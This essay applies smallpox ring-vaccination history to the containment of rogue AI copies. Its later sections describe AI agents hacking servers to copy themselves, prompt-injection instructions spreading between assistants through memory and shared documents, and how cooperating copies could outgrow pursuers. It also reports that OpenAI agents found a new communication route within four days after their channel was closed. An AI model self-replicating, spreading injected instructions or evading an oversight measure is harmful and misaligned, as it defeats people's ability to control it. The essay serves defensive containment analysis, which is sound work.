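In June 1968 Foege proposed that the rest of West and Central Africa do the same. Studies in Dahomey (now Benin) and Pakistan had also found that smallpox spread slowly, and in one heavily infected Indian district no more than 1% of villages had the disease at any time. He wanted teams to start in September and October, when cases were at their seasonal low, and break the few remaining chains of transmission before cases rose again. Every country except Nigeria adopted the plan. In the nine countries with cases, the share of cases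 that teams found through their own searches rose from 5% in the first half of the year to 68% in November. The region had its last case in May 1970. In *Confronting emerging infections* (1998), Foege admits that nobody knew how to eradicate smallpox when the effort began.

### Tighter containment after 1973

The programme's original handbook gave containment and disinfection only seven pages. Some of the advice came from a textbook and was of little use, such as an instruction to iron both sides of each page of a patient's letters. In the early years, teams vaccinated in the middle of the day and missed people who were out. Even so, these measures were usually enough to end an outbreak in Africa and South America, though sometimes only after several more generations of cases.

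Until the summer of 1974, teams in Asia isolated the patient, searched quickly for other cases, and vaccinated the patient's household and about 30 nearby households, but outbreaks they thought they had contained persisted and spread to other areas. Local customs added to the spread. In parts of India, relatives and friends traditionally visited people who were very ill, and in Indonesia families often carried children with smallpox from house to house for comfort.

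When cases fell that summer, the Indian programme had time to study its failures. From then on, it put one staff member in charge of each outbreak. This team leader drew a map of the village and had a number painted on every door. Workers listed every resident by name before bringing out the vaccine, because they had found that families hid fewer people that way. Vaccinating the village took one to three days. One vaccinator stayed for 28 days after the last patient fell ill, a period later extended to 42 days, to vaccinate visitors and watch for new cases. Other teams went from house to house within 8 to 10 kilometres, which in crowded areas could mean contacting more than 10,000 people.

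The programme also hired four guards for each patient's house. Workers nailed shut every door except one, and two guards were on duty there at all times. The guards vaccinated visitors and wrote down their names, and they brought the patient food, water and firewood so he had no reason to leave. The programme paid the guards only after the patient's last scabs had fallen off. If a supervisor found the house unguarded, all four lost their jobs and their wages. In Ethiopia and Somalia, where many people lived in tents, staff sometimes built a separate hut fenced with thornbush. Patients there, who had the mild strain, were reluctant to stay inside, but more agreed once the programme promised them new clothes on recovery.

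The programme counted a ring as a failure if any new case appeared more than 20 days after containment began. Those 20 days allowed time to finish vaccinating and for illness to appear in people vaccinated too late to be protected. In India, containment failed by this measure in 25 to 30% of outbreaks in 1974 and 5% in 1975. From early 1975, a senior epidemiologist investigated every failure.

### Overtaking the virus

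Containment could work because the teams had time to act after someone was infected. *Ring Vaccination and Smallpox Control* (Kretzschmar, van den Hof and colleagues, 2004) assumes that a person who catches smallpox cannot infect anyone else for 12 to 15 days, and that vaccination within four days of infection prevents the disease. Lane puts the limit for vaccination at about three days.

Suppose a man becomes infectious on 1 March and infects his wife and a colleague that day. A doctor diagnoses him on 3 March. The team finds his wife the next day and vaccinates her, three days after her infection, which is soon enough to prevent the disease. The team doesn't find the colleague until 6 March, a day too late. But the colleague cannot infect anyone before 13 March, so the team has a week to vaccinate his family and arrange to isolate him when he falls ill.

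The same West African campaign also vaccinated children against measles, but measles could not be contained this way because one case often led to six or more others and the chains of transmission were difficult to trace. In the cities, a mass campaign reduced measles cases by about half for only a year.

### How much each step contributes

Kretzschmar and colleagues simulated a smallpox outbreak that starts with one person in a population with no immunity. In their model, each patient meets about 2 close contacts and 15 casual ones a day, and a close contact is five times as likely as a casual one to catch the disease. With no response, each patient infects 5.23 others on average (R = 5.23), and about 40% of infections are among close contacts.

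Isolating patients as soon as a doctor diagnoses them cuts R to 1.65, so the outbreak still grows. About 0.66 of that comes from close contacts and 0.99 from casual ones. The model then assumes that teams find and vaccinate 95% of close contacts within a day, and half of casual contacts within three days. If all the contacts they found stopped spreading the virus, R would be

0.05 × 0.66 + 0.50 × 0.99 ≈ 0.53.

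Kretzschmar and colleagues obtain this figure when teams also monitor contacts and prevent those who fall ill from infecting anybody. With vaccination alone, R is 0.67 because the vaccine reaches some contacts too late. The averages below come from 500 simulated outbreaks for each response and exclude infected contacts whom the team vaccinated or isolated in time.

| Response | R | Average number infected | Average duration |
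|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.23 | keeps growing | – |
| Isolation only | 1.65 | keeps growing | – |
| Isolation and ring vaccination | 0.67 | 15 | 82 days |
| Isolation, ring vaccination and monitoring | 0.53 | 6 | 53 days |

If each patient infected an average of 0.67 others, a single case would lead to a total of 1/(1 − 0.67), or about 3 cases, not 15. The larger figure reflects the model's assumption that doctors diagnose the first patient later, since nobody is expecting smallpox. Outcomes also vary widely by chance. With ring vaccination, some simulated outbreaks ended with the first patient, while one reached 123 people. The longest lasted 334 days, so a health department could do everything right and still see cases for most of a year.

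Ring vaccination is much less likely to control an outbreak if doctors diagnose every patient more than a day later than the model's baseline, unless teams also monitor contacts. It can also fail if the virus is more contagious. When teams trace half of casual contacts within three days, vaccination alone controls the outbreak only if R0 is below about 7. Adding monitoring raises the limit to about 10. Published estimates of R0 for smallpox range from 3 to 20. If R0 were 10.46, twice the baseline, teams without monitoring would need to vaccinate about 80% of casual contacts in time. R would then be 0.91, and the average outbreak would infect 101 people over 229 days.

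Monitoring may matter more than Kretzschmar's figures suggest, because vaccination after infection may not work so well. House, Hall and colleagues (2010), in *Contingency planning for a deliberate release of smallpox in Great Britain*, assume that it succeeds only 30% of the time. They also assume that 90% of patients enter isolation just before the rash, when they have caused only a tenth of the infections they otherwise would. Isolation alone then brings R down to 0.95, which matches the result from Fraser's formula. House and colleagues still favour vaccinating locally around cases over vaccinating the whole country. At their assumed risk of one death per 100,000 vaccinations, vaccinating the 70% of Britain's 57 million people who could safely have the vaccine would kill about 400.

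### Having enough vaccinators

In Kretzschmar's model, tracing takes the same time however many cases there are, but real teams can fall behind. Each patient adds more contacts to trace, and if the lists grow faster than the staff can work through them, the vaccine arrives too late and more people fall ill.

*Logistics of community smallpox control through contact tracing and ring vaccination* (Porco, Holbrook and colleagues, 2004) included this limit in a simulation. The simulation introduced ten cases into a population of 10,000 and counted an outbreak as contained if it stayed below 500 cases over 250 days. Teams traced 95% of household contacts, 80% of workplace and social contacts, and no casual ones. In most simulations, tracing one to five people a day for each introduced case, or 10 to 50 a day in all, was enough to contain the outbreak. Ring vaccination sometimes failed if smallpox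 spread very quickly to contacts, but mass vaccination could still control it.

The tracing rates are high but plausible. Porco and colleagues checked San Francisco's records for meningococcal disease, another dangerous infection that calls for fast tracing. In 13 investigations, health workers reached all 62 household contacts and 32 of the 38 contacts at work or in social groups. But these investigations were small, and a health department facing hundreds of smallpox cases might do worse.

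After India's first national search in 1973, many areas had far more outbreaks than existing staff could handle. Teams could form the tighter rings of 1974 only once the number of outbreaks fell and the programme recruited more people. The programme eventually aimed to have one surveillance team for every 25 active outbreaks, with each team visiting all of its outbreaks at least once a week.

### A trial against Ebola

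Nobody can run a trial of ring vaccination against smallpox now, but Ana Maria Henao-Restrepo of WHO and her colleagues ran one against Ebola in Guinea in 2015. They drew a ring of contacts, and contacts of contacts, around each newly confirmed patient, and randomly assigned each ring to vaccination immediately or 21 days later. Health workers monitored contacts in both groups, so any difference between the groups should have come from the timing of the vaccine.

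The interim results covered 90 rings and 7,651 people. The researchers counted only cases that began at least 10 days after the random assignment, because anyone who fell ill sooner had probably caught Ebola before the vaccine could work. There were no such cases among people in the immediate group who got the vaccine, and 16 in the delayed group. The estimated efficacy was 100%, with a 95% confidence interval of 75% to 100%.

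The result for the ring as a whole is less certain. Some people in the rings refused vaccination, and others, including children, were ineligible. When the researchers counted everyone, the estimated benefit of immediate vaccination fell to about 76%, and the confidence interval was wide enough to include no benefit. The trial is therefore strong evidence that the vaccine protects the people who receive it, but weak evidence that vaccinating a ring protects the unvaccinated people inside it.

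### Did the rings depend on mass vaccination?

Some epidemiologists credit most of smallpox eradication to the mass vaccination that came before the rings. In an essay from National Academies Press, Roy Anderson lists smallpox eradication as the most notable success of mass vaccination, and Porco and colleagues acknowledge that the credit given to rings is contested. The dispute matters to anyone who wants to copy ring vaccination, because a new threat might spread through a population with no immunity.

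There is considerable support for the sceptics in West Africa's record. Teams continued mass vaccination throughout Foege's new strategy and gave more vaccinations each week than before. Nigeria, which had 40% of the region's cases from 1967 to 1970, chose to finish its mass campaign first, and its cases also fell sharply. In *Smallpox eradication in West and Central Africa*, Foege, Millar and Henderson (1998) describe a coordinated campaign of mass vaccination and containment, and claim only that containment ended transmission much sooner than they had expected.

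Modelling also suggests that existing immunity matters more for ring vaccination than for mass vaccination. HealthDay's *Mass Vaccination Unnecessary for Smallpox* describes simulations in which health workers vaccinated either 80% of patients' contacts or 80% of the whole population. If people over 30 still had some immunity, smallpox killed 0.5 people per 1,000 with targeted vaccination and 0.2 with mass vaccination. With no immunity, it killed nearly 11 per 1,000 with targeted vaccination and about 1 with mass vaccination. Targeted vaccination still prevented most of the 97 deaths per 1,000 that occurred with no vaccination.

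*Emergency response to a smallpox attack* (Kaplan, Craft and Wein, 2002) argues for mass vaccination after an attack on a large US city. Lane objects that it assumes teams would find only half of contacts and that patients would infect others before they had symptoms. The second assumption matters a great deal because it removes the time teams need to vaccinate contacts before the virus spreads further. It also conflicts with what investigators saw in the field, so the paper's result applies better to a disease that spreads before symptoms than to smallpox.

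There is good evidence that mass vaccination was not enough on its own. Foege's team vaccinated 88% of the Nigerian city of Abakaliki, which then had an outbreak of 33 cases. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems* reports that a 1969 survey in Central Java found that more than 95% of 23 million people had been vaccinated, yet the province had over 1,700 cases that year, nearly all among people the vaccinators had missed. If immune people were spread evenly, 95% coverage would mean that each case of a disease with an R0 of 5 infected only 0.25 others on average, and the disease would die out. But unvaccinated people tend to live near one another, and vaccinators with targets to meet went back to easy groups such as schoolchildren.

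Rings also worked in some places with little immunity. Seven of Sierra Leone's 13 districts were free of smallpox before mass vaccination was due to start there. The first three outbreaks in eastern Nigeria were in an area where few people had been vaccinated. However, smallpox did not normally persist in that area and might have died out more slowly without the rings.

The evidence from India comes closest to separating the effect of rings from that of immunity. Smallpox had persisted there despite high immunity, but cases began to fall faster and faster in June 1974, after searches had improved and as containment became stricter. Immunity cannot explain the timing, because it was already high. But nobody tried rings in India without high immunity, so we cannot tell whether they would have worked alone. Immunity probably lowered R enough for hurried, incomplete rings to succeed in much of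 Africa, where the disease also spread slowly. In the crowded parts of India, immunity was not enough to make up for careless containment.

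## Whether a ring can close around copies of an AI

A response team that found a rogue copy running on a server could follow the smallpox procedure almost step by step. It would confirm the case, isolate it, list and protect its contacts, and then look for the copy that produced it. Whether this would end the outbreak depends on how each step would work on computers and how quickly a copy can make another.

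### What the steps become

A contact is a machine or an account that the copy can reach. Suppose a company finds a rogue copy on one of its servers. The server stores passwords for two cloud accounts and can open connections to 40 other machines in the company. Those 42 machines and accounts form the first ring, and whatever they can reach forms the second. In a small company, the second ring may include every machine and account, much as the second ring around a smallpox patient often included the whole village.

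For an AI copy, the equivalent of isolating a smallpox patient is disconnecting the server it runs on. The company cuts the server off from the network, or the cloud provider suspends the account, and no one has to stand guard for weeks as they did at patients' homes. The copy's files stay on the disk, where someone could start them again.

The equivalent of the vaccine is a patch that closes the weakness the copy used, along with new passwords and keys that make the stolen ones useless. The response team can work much faster than the vaccinators, who needed up to three days for one village. An administrator can send a patch to thousands of machines in an evening, and a provider can cancel every key on an account almost at once.

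In other ways a software patch is worse than the smallpox vaccine. The vaccine still worked if given within about four days of infection, but a patch does nothing for a machine that a copy has already taken over, so the owner has to wipe and rebuild it. A patch also closes only one security hole, whereas one smallpox vaccine protected against both strains of the virus.

The list of contacts is the hardest part to apply to AI. A smallpox patient could usually name the people at risk, but a copy that can break into computers needs no earlier connection to its next host. Any machine on the internet is a contact if it has a weakness the copy can use, so a ring around one company does not protect the others.

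### A test of copying from machine to machine

The best measurements of how quickly an AI system can copy itself to another computer come from Palisade Research's May 2026 experiment, described in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*. In each run, the researchers gave an AI agent one written instruction to break into a named server, copy a language model and its supporting software onto it, and start the model there. The agent then worked without human help. The servers belonged to the researchers, and each had a single deliberate weakness. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests.

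Four of the models came from Qwen, a family of open-weight models, which anyone can download. These four copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot transfer their own weights, so they installed the weights of the largest Qwen model instead.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate, leaving out refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
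| Qwen3.5-35B | 26 | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 0 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |

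If refusals counted as failures, the largest Qwen model would have succeeded in 7% of runs. But a system that had already gone rogue would presumably not refuse, and anyone can remove the safety training from an open-weight model by training it further. The last column is therefore the better guide to ability. In that column, Claude rose from 6% to 81% in nine months.

Palisade's researchers then tested whether the copies could copy themselves again. They started the largest Qwen model from machines that earlier runs had set up and pointed it at new servers. Excluding refusals, it succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first hop, 9% at the second and 6% at the third.

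For the final demonstration, the researchers started Qwen3.6-27B once, on a rented machine in Canada. It copied itself to a machine in the United States, that copy made another in Finland, and the Finnish copy made another in India. Each hop used a different weakness, so a patch for the first would not have protected the next machine. The three hops took 2 hours 41 minutes, about 54 minutes each, and then the researchers stopped the chain. One chain is weak evidence of typical speed, but they put the time per copy across their runs at 30 to 60 minutes.

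A generation of smallpox took about two weeks, some 375 times as long as a generation of AI copies, so teams had days to reach a patient's contacts. A team that found an AI copy at nine in the morning might learn by ten that one of the copy's contacts had already made another.

Even with fast hops, copies may multiply slowly, because most attempts failed. Suppose that copies had an endless supply of servers as weak as these and that every attempt took 54 minutes, whether or not it worked. At a success rate of one in three, a copy produces one successor in three attempts on average, so R reaches 1 if the copy survives 2 hours 41 minutes. At the third hop's 6% success rate, R reaches 1 after about 14 hours. To keep R below 1, pursuers would have to remove the average copy sooner than that. The median company takes ten days to detect an intrusion, according to a 2024 report by the security firm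 Mandiant that Palisade's researchers cite. In ten days a copy could make 268 attempts and, even at 6%, produce about 17 successors.

Targets are limited, however, and the experiment made finding and attacking them much easier. The servers had none of the firewalls and intrusion detection that a careful company would install. The instruction named the server to attack, whereas a copy at large would have to find its own. That server would also need a powerful graphics processor and, for the largest Qwen model, room for about 119 gigabytes of weights. Few internet-facing servers have such processors, and the researchers think that finding vulnerable ones is probably the main obstacle to copying outside the laboratory.

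That obstacle works rather like immunity. A machine that cannot run the model cannot catch it, so defenders could patch and monitor the machines that can, a far shorter list than all the computers on the internet. The protection will weaken as capable models shrink. Qwen3.6-27B did better than a model more than four times its size, and it needed only one data-centre processor instead of two. The list also would not help against a copy that had money and rented a suitable machine.

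### Which machines belong in the ring

Searching quickly doesn't help much if the team doesn't know where to look. Contact tracing starts from a known case, and most models of it assume that every case eventually sets off a search and that the search moves much faster than the disease. De Meijere, Pugliese and colleagues (2026), in *To trace or not to trace*, dropped both assumptions. In their model, some infected people seek treatment, which leads to their contacts being traced. Others recover without treatment, and nobody traces their contacts. When too many people recover untreated, the epidemic can become uncontrollable.

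Rogue copies could easily take the second route. An owner might notice that a server is slow and rebuild it without asking why, or a cloud provider might close an account because a payment failed. Either action would erase the copy and the record of where it sent its successors. Such removals lower R a little but leave pursuers nothing to trace. Requiring owners to examine a suspect machine before wiping it would slow every case, but it might still be worthwhile.

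Investigators will probably begin with the logs, which record the connections a copy has made but not the ones it could have made. Yoshiaki Takashita works out how much that matters in *Reachability, Not Observation*, a preprint from September 2026. His smallest example has four machines, A, B, C and D, and a defender who wants to keep A and B apart from C and D. In even minutes, A is linked to B and C to D. In odd minutes, A is linked to C and B to D. If the defender looks in an even minute, she sees no link between the two halves and blocks nothing. A program on A can then move to B in that minute and to D in the next.

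Takashita then simulated 16,384 machines with links that rotate in a similar way through a cycle of 14 steps. Two links between the halves were always on, and another 8,192 were all on during the same single step of each cycle. A defender who looked at a random moment would usually see 2 links, but would have to block 8,194 to separate the halves permanently. Her chance of containing the spread rises only in proportion to how long she watches, so watching half the cycle gives her an even chance. If she knew the schedule exactly, she could block each link only when it was on, using an average of 587 blocks at a time, but a clock error of one step would make them all useless.

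Real networks change much less than the simulated one. Takashita also compared monthly records of the links between the large networks that make up the internet, from September 2024 to September 2026. About 1.5 to 1.6 times as many links existed at some point in the two years as at any one moment, so a ring drawn from a single snapshot would miss a third of them or slightly more. The gap is far larger in the simulation because its network was designed to rotate. However, links between whole networks change more slowly than the connections of one program. A copy that used each stolen password once and rented a new server every few days might look more like the simulation than like the internet.

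A ring was easier to close in a village because the people a smallpox patient met last week were mostly the people he would meet next week. *Reachability, Not Observation* cites this persistence as the reason vaccinating a person's most recent contact works well.

Takashita proposes drawing the boundary from the paths that exist. He planted eight security holes in a trading program. A check that followed every path the program could take found all eight, while a check against a list of forbidden terms, which was already in use, found two. Investigators could likewise list everything that a compromised server's passwords and permissions would open, whether or not the logs show a visit. Many of the machines on that list would never have been in danger. The Indian programme accepted the same kind of waste when it sent teams from house to house for 8 to 10 kilometres around each outbreak.

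For agents that their owners still control, a limit set in advance might work better than any ring. Takashita considers an agent that must ask permission each time it starts another. If each agent asks to start five, and people approve more than one request in five, R is above 1 and the number of agents keeps growing. Refusing some requests is therefore not enough, but a fixed cap on the total number of agents stops the growth without anyone having to trace it.

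### Instructions that pass between agents

Malicious instructions, like weights, can spread from one AI system to another. Many people now use assistants that keep notes between sessions and act on them later. If a malicious instruction gets into those notes, it can direct the assistant to pass the same instruction on to other assistants. Researchers have begun to describe such outbreaks in epidemiological terms, and this work is the nearest thing yet to a measured R for AI agents.

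In *AgentWorm*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested an instruction of this kind on OpenClaw, which is open-source software for running assistants and has more than 40,000 active installations. They ran 2,250 trials on a closed network, using five language models. A trial succeeded only if the instruction survived in the assistant's settings, took effect after a restart and spread to other assistants. Overall, 63% of trials succeeded, ranging from 40% for the most resistant model to 84% for the least resistant.

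Zhang and colleagues projected an R0 of 2.0 to 4.2 by multiplying each model's success rate by five, the number of other assistants they assumed an assistant would meet in a round of contacts. Had they assumed one, the same trials would have given 0.4 to 0.84. The R0 also covers only one round, not the whole time an assistant stays infected. They acknowledge that busy channels and watchful owners would slow the spread in practice.

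A person who recovered from smallpox could not catch it again, but an assistant that has been cleaned can pick up the same instruction an hour later. In their projection, even if owners cleaned half of all infected assistants in every round, between 37% and 58% would be infected at any time. Isolation and cleaning remove cases but do not make assistants immune, so immunity has to come from something else.

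OpenClaw already includes a setting that confines the assistant's actions to a temporary space, so that nothing it changes there outlasts the session. With this setting on, no attack succeeded in the trials. Limiting the commands an assistant may run, a more familiar precaution, blocked the harmful part of the instruction every time, but the instruction still spread in 70% of trials, compared with 76% without the precaution. Zhang and colleagues call the assistants in these trials asymptomatic carriers. A vaccine that worked like this precaution would hide cases from the searchers and leave the outbreak almost as large. None of the 82 readable public configuration files had the temporary-space setting turned on, though people who publish their files may not be typical users.

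The assistants in those trials could send each other messages. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of people whose private assistants never communicated, so an instruction could travel only in documents that people shared and asked their assistants to read. In 12 simulated outbreaks among 30 assistants, the instruction still reached 60 to 80% of them with the most resistant of the four models and 90 to 100% with the two least resistant.

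The researchers then worked out which assistant had infected which. Depending on the model, assistants infected early in an outbreak passed the instruction to an average of 1.3 to 2.1 others. R later fell below 1, as fewer uninfected assistants remained. These numbers were measured in the outbreaks, so they are better evidence than a projection, but they rest on only 19 to 30 early infections per model. One assistant that infected 19 others accounts for much of the highest average.

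Transmission was very uneven, which the averages don't show. Of the 318 infected assistants, 53% infected nobody, while the most prolific fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. Epidemiologists call this superspreading and have seen it in SARS and COVID-19. It was marked in three of the four models, and each of the three largest spreaders was the assistant whose documents the most other assistants read.

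When transmission is uneven, a small team should put more effort into tracing infections back to their source. A ring around an infected assistant chosen at random would usually protect contacts that were never going to catch anything from it. The source of its infection is more likely to be a superspreader, because superspreaders infect more assistants. De Meijere and colleagues note that earlier work found backward tracing particularly effective in these conditions. The smallpox teams also traced sources, although their records often made this difficult.

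The source may also be a document. In one simulated outbreak, a single file directly infected 14 assistants over 41 time steps and, through them, accounted for 22 of the 30 infections. Cleaning an assistant's memory did not end such an outbreak because the file could reinfect the assistant, much as contaminated bedding could carry smallpox. In another outbreak, one chain of infections caused no new infections for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants. The median time from one infection to the next it caused was 10 steps, so a team that left after two generations, or 20 steps, without a new infection would have left too early.

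In both studies, only a short text spreads. Nobody has to move a 119-gigabyte file or find a machine that can run it, because the model is already running on hardware that someone else pays for. This removes the obstacle that limited copying in Palisade's experiment, along with the large transfers and heavy processor use that might reveal a copy.

Once found, infected assistants are also much easier to deal with than copies running on stolen weights. An infected assistant has an owner who wants it to work properly and can reset it, and the company that supplies the model can filter what reaches it, whereas a copy on stolen weights has no cooperative owner and no supplier. *Share-Borne AI Virus* reports that an ordinary classifier, used to check what assistants stored in memory, flagged all 104 of the infected memories in the main test. Crawley and Tanaka would count an infected assistant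 as a new member of a population if it helped to add others, so the two kinds of spread could occur together. But an R of 1.3 to 2.1 among assistants that read each other's documents cannot be used as the R for copies that must find their own hardware.

### When copies work together

The R discussed so far applies to copies or assistants that each spread on their own. Crawley and Tanaka also model a population whose members cooperate, where R depends on the population's size.

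Without cooperation, the population grows when each attempt's chance of success is greater than μ/κ, where μ is the fraction of copies lost in each interval and κ is the number of copies a successful attempt adds. If a fifth of the copies disappear in each interval and a successful attempt adds two, the threshold is 0.2/2, or 10%. Copies that succeed 5% of the time will then die out, however many there are.

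Now suppose that N copies make one joint attempt, dividing up the search for a way into new machines and sharing what they find. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and because every copy can use the result, a success adds κ new members for each existing one. Growth still requires p(N) to be above μ/κ, but p(N) now rises with N.

To work out how fast it rises, Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Each extra level of depth multiplies the work by a constant factor and resolves a constant share of the cases that would otherwise fail. If N copies do N times as much useful work as one, the result is

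p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × N^(−β),

where p₁ is the success rate of a single copy and β, the collaboration gain, measures how much extra copies help. Every doubling of the population multiplies the chance of failure by 2^(−β).

In an illustration with invented numbers, p₁ = 5% and β = 0.01, which gives p(N) = 1 − 0.95 × N^(−0.01). Losses and additions are the same as before, so the threshold is still 10%.

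| Copies working together | Chance that an attempt succeeds | R | Change per interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 0.50 | −10% |
| 10 | 7.2% | 0.72 | −5.7% |
| 100 | 9.3% | 0.93 | −1.4% |
| 223 | 10.0% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 11.3% | 1.13 | +2.7% |
| 10,000 | 13.4% | 1.34 | +6.7% |

The critical population size is the break-even point, where p(N) equals 10%. This gives N = (0.95/0.90)^(1/0.01), or about 223 copies. Smaller populations shrink and larger ones grow, even though each copy is equally capable in both. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Clyde Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

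Smallpox had no minimum size of this sort. One infected traveller could restart the disease in a country that had eliminated it, so the programme had to bring cases to zero. People hunting a population of cooperating AI copies might only need to reduce it below the critical size, after which ordinary losses would eliminate the remaining copies.

It matters how far below the critical size the population falls. If pursuers cut 1,000 copies to 200, the population then shrinks by only 0.2% per interval, and a little luck could bring it back above the critical size. At 50 copies it shrinks by 2.7%. The ordinary losses must also continue. If the pursuers relax after their success and the share of copies lost in each interval falls from 20% to 10%, the required success rate drops to 5% and a single copy can sustain itself. If they instead raise losses to 25%, the critical size rises to about 3,700.

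The model also suggests cutting the copies off from one another, an approach that has no counterpart in smallpox. If a population of 1,000 is split into ten groups of 100 that cannot communicate, each group is below the critical size before any copies are removed. OpenAI did something like this in July when it deleted its agents' messages and closed the flaw they had used, but within four days the agents were communicating by another route.

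More capable models lower the critical size. If a single copy succeeds 6% of the time instead of 5%, the critical size in the illustration drops from 223 to about 77. At 8% it is 9, and at 10% there is no minimum. Each new generation of models could therefore allow a population to grow from a size that was previously too small. Crawley and Tanaka want developers to re-estimate the critical size for each generation and to increase the number of agents they run together in stages, staying below it.

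These results come from a self-described toy theory and depend heavily on how cooperation works. The theory assumes, for instance, that the share of copies lost does not depend on the size of the population, although a large population might be easier to notice. In its main example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and sees a population that would shrink, but the critical size, above which a population grows, is about 463. If a shared communication channel limits how much work the agents can do together, the critical size rises to about 550. With that limit, if cooperation helps less than about three-quarters as much, no population can grow. If agents in large groups get in each other's way, a population can grow only when it has between about 761 and 2,610 agents. Pursuers who cut such a population from 3,000 to 2,000 would cause it to grow instead of shrink, unless the copies had already avoided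 the crowding by dividing into smaller groups.

There is very little evidence on the true value of β. Crawley and Tanaka fitted their formula to results that OpenAI published for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, and on a test of computer-security skill they got values between 0.025 and 0.069. Replacing the 0.01 in the illustration above with those values would reduce the critical size from 223 copies to between 2 and 9. But each fit rests on three data points, and the test did not involve adding members to a population. OpenAI has since run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem, but its published results for groups of agents on computer-security tasks cover at most 16 agents.

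## A target that does not respond to the hunt

The smallpox virus stayed the same while the Indian programme tightened its containment procedure. When a vaccination ring failed, the usual cause was a late vaccinator or a family that had hidden a patient. Staff could spend years correcting their own mistakes, and what they learned from one outbreak still held in the next. People hunting rogue AI systems might not have that advantage.

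### One vaccine for every district

Variola is a DNA virus whose copying enzyme corrects most of its own errors. Influenza's does not, which is one reason manufacturers have to update the flu vaccine almost every year. Smallpox vaccine needed no such updates. It contained live vaccinia, a related virus that rarely causes serious illness. The encyclopaedia article *Smallpox vaccine* explains that the two viruses are similar enough for antibodies against vaccinia to protect against smallpox too. A variola variant that could infect vaccinated people would have had hundreds of millions of extra hosts by the 1960s, but no such variant is known to have spread.

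The vaccine did not have to be the same everywhere. In 1967 WHO sent a questionnaire to every producer of freeze-dried vaccine it could identify, and 59 laboratories replied. *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*, another chapter of the official history, reports that 23 of them used a strain of vaccinia called Lister, 7 used one from New York and 7 one from Paris, while the rest used various others or did not know. One African laboratory turned out to be growing a mixture of vaccinia and cowpox. Most laboratories grew the virus on the skin of calves, and others used sheep or water-buffaloes.

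WHO's main worry was whether the vaccine virus in the vial was still alive. Liquid vaccine lost its strength within a few days unless kept cold. *Lessons and Benefits*, also from the official history, lists failed vaccinations in warm climates among the reasons smallpox persisted so long after Jenner's discovery. Properly prepared freeze-dried vaccine stayed potent for over a month in tropical heat, but many makers did not prepare it properly. WHO's standard required 100 million infectious units per millilitre after four weeks at 37°C, and only 16 of the 59 laboratories reported that their last three batches had all met it. Another 15 reported no heat test, probably because they had never done one.

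WHO arranged for reference laboratories to test vaccine samples, sent consultants to producers and supplied them with standard virus to grow. After 1971, countries with eradication programmes used only freeze-dried vaccine. The medical news publisher Healio (2013) reports that developing countries came to produce more than 80% of the supply. The standard these producers had to meet was fixed, so a laboratory that learned to make good vaccine in 1968 was still making the right vaccine in 1975.

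The bifurcated needle, which the programme adopted in 1968, solved the remaining problem of getting the vaccine into the skin. A vaccinator dipped it in the vial to pick up one dose between its two prongs, then pricked the upper arm about 15 times in a few seconds. This used roughly a quarter as much vaccine as older methods, and a new recruit could learn it in an hour or less. According to the Center for Global Development, one vaccination could prevent smallpox for at least a decade, and some studies found traces of protection after 30 years. Someone trained in Sierra Leone could do the same work in Bihar with the same kind of needle and vial.

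### Malaria and blind evolution

Some targets, such as variola, do not change in response to a campaign. Others evolve without understanding the campaign, because the individuals that happen to withstand it leave more descendants. A target may also include someone who watches the campaign and works out how to defeat it.

Malaria evolved in response to the campaign against it. The World Health Assembly committed WHO to eradicating the disease in 1955, four years before making the same commitment on smallpox. Malaria is caused by parasites that *Anopheles* mosquitoes carry from person to person. WHO relied mainly on the insecticide DDT, which workers sprayed on the inside walls of houses, where mosquitoes rest after biting. It went on killing them for months. The parasite needs ten days or more to develop inside a mosquito before it can infect anybody, so the programme did not have to kill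 every mosquito as long as few lived that long. Health workers also gave patients chloroquine, a cheap drug that killed the parasite in the blood.

The planners knew that mosquitoes could become resistant to DDT. Scientists in Greece had seen it in 1951, about five years after large-scale spraying began there. WHO treated this as a reason to hurry. It planned to spray intensively for a few years, clear the parasite from the population, and stop before resistance had spread.

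Resistance can spread quickly when a campaign kills most of the mosquitoes that lack it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one mosquito in a million can survive DDT, and that in each generation spraying kills 90% of ordinary mosquitoes but only 10% of resistant ones. The ratio of resistant to ordinary mosquitoes is then multiplied by nine each generation. After six generations, about a third of mosquitoes are resistant, and after seven, more than four-fifths. In practice resistance took years to spread, partly because many mosquitoes never touched a sprayed wall. More thorough spraying gives resistant mosquitoes a greater advantage.

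Malaria parasites evolved as well, and by about 1960 chloroquine was failing to cure some patients in South-East Asia and South America. In 1969 the World Health Assembly accepted that many countries could not eradicate malaria with the means they had, and gave up the worldwide goal for the time being. In India, spraying had cut malaria from an estimated 75 million cases a year to about 100,000 by the mid-1960s, but in 1976 the country recorded more than 6 million.

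Resistance was only one of the causes of the malaria programme's failure. Donors lost interest and money ran short. Many countries lacked the health services to find the last cases, and some families refused to have their walls sprayed. The programme had also left out most of tropical Africa, where malaria was worst. The smallpox programme had several of the same problems, including poor reporting and too little money, but the vaccine kept working while staff dealt with them.

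### Conficker and its writers

The closest well-documented precedent for a campaign against an opponent who plans is the fight against Conficker. Conficker was a worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine over a network, and it attacked computers running Microsoft Windows. It could not plan, but its unknown writers could, and they released new versions as defenders found ways to interfere with the old ones.

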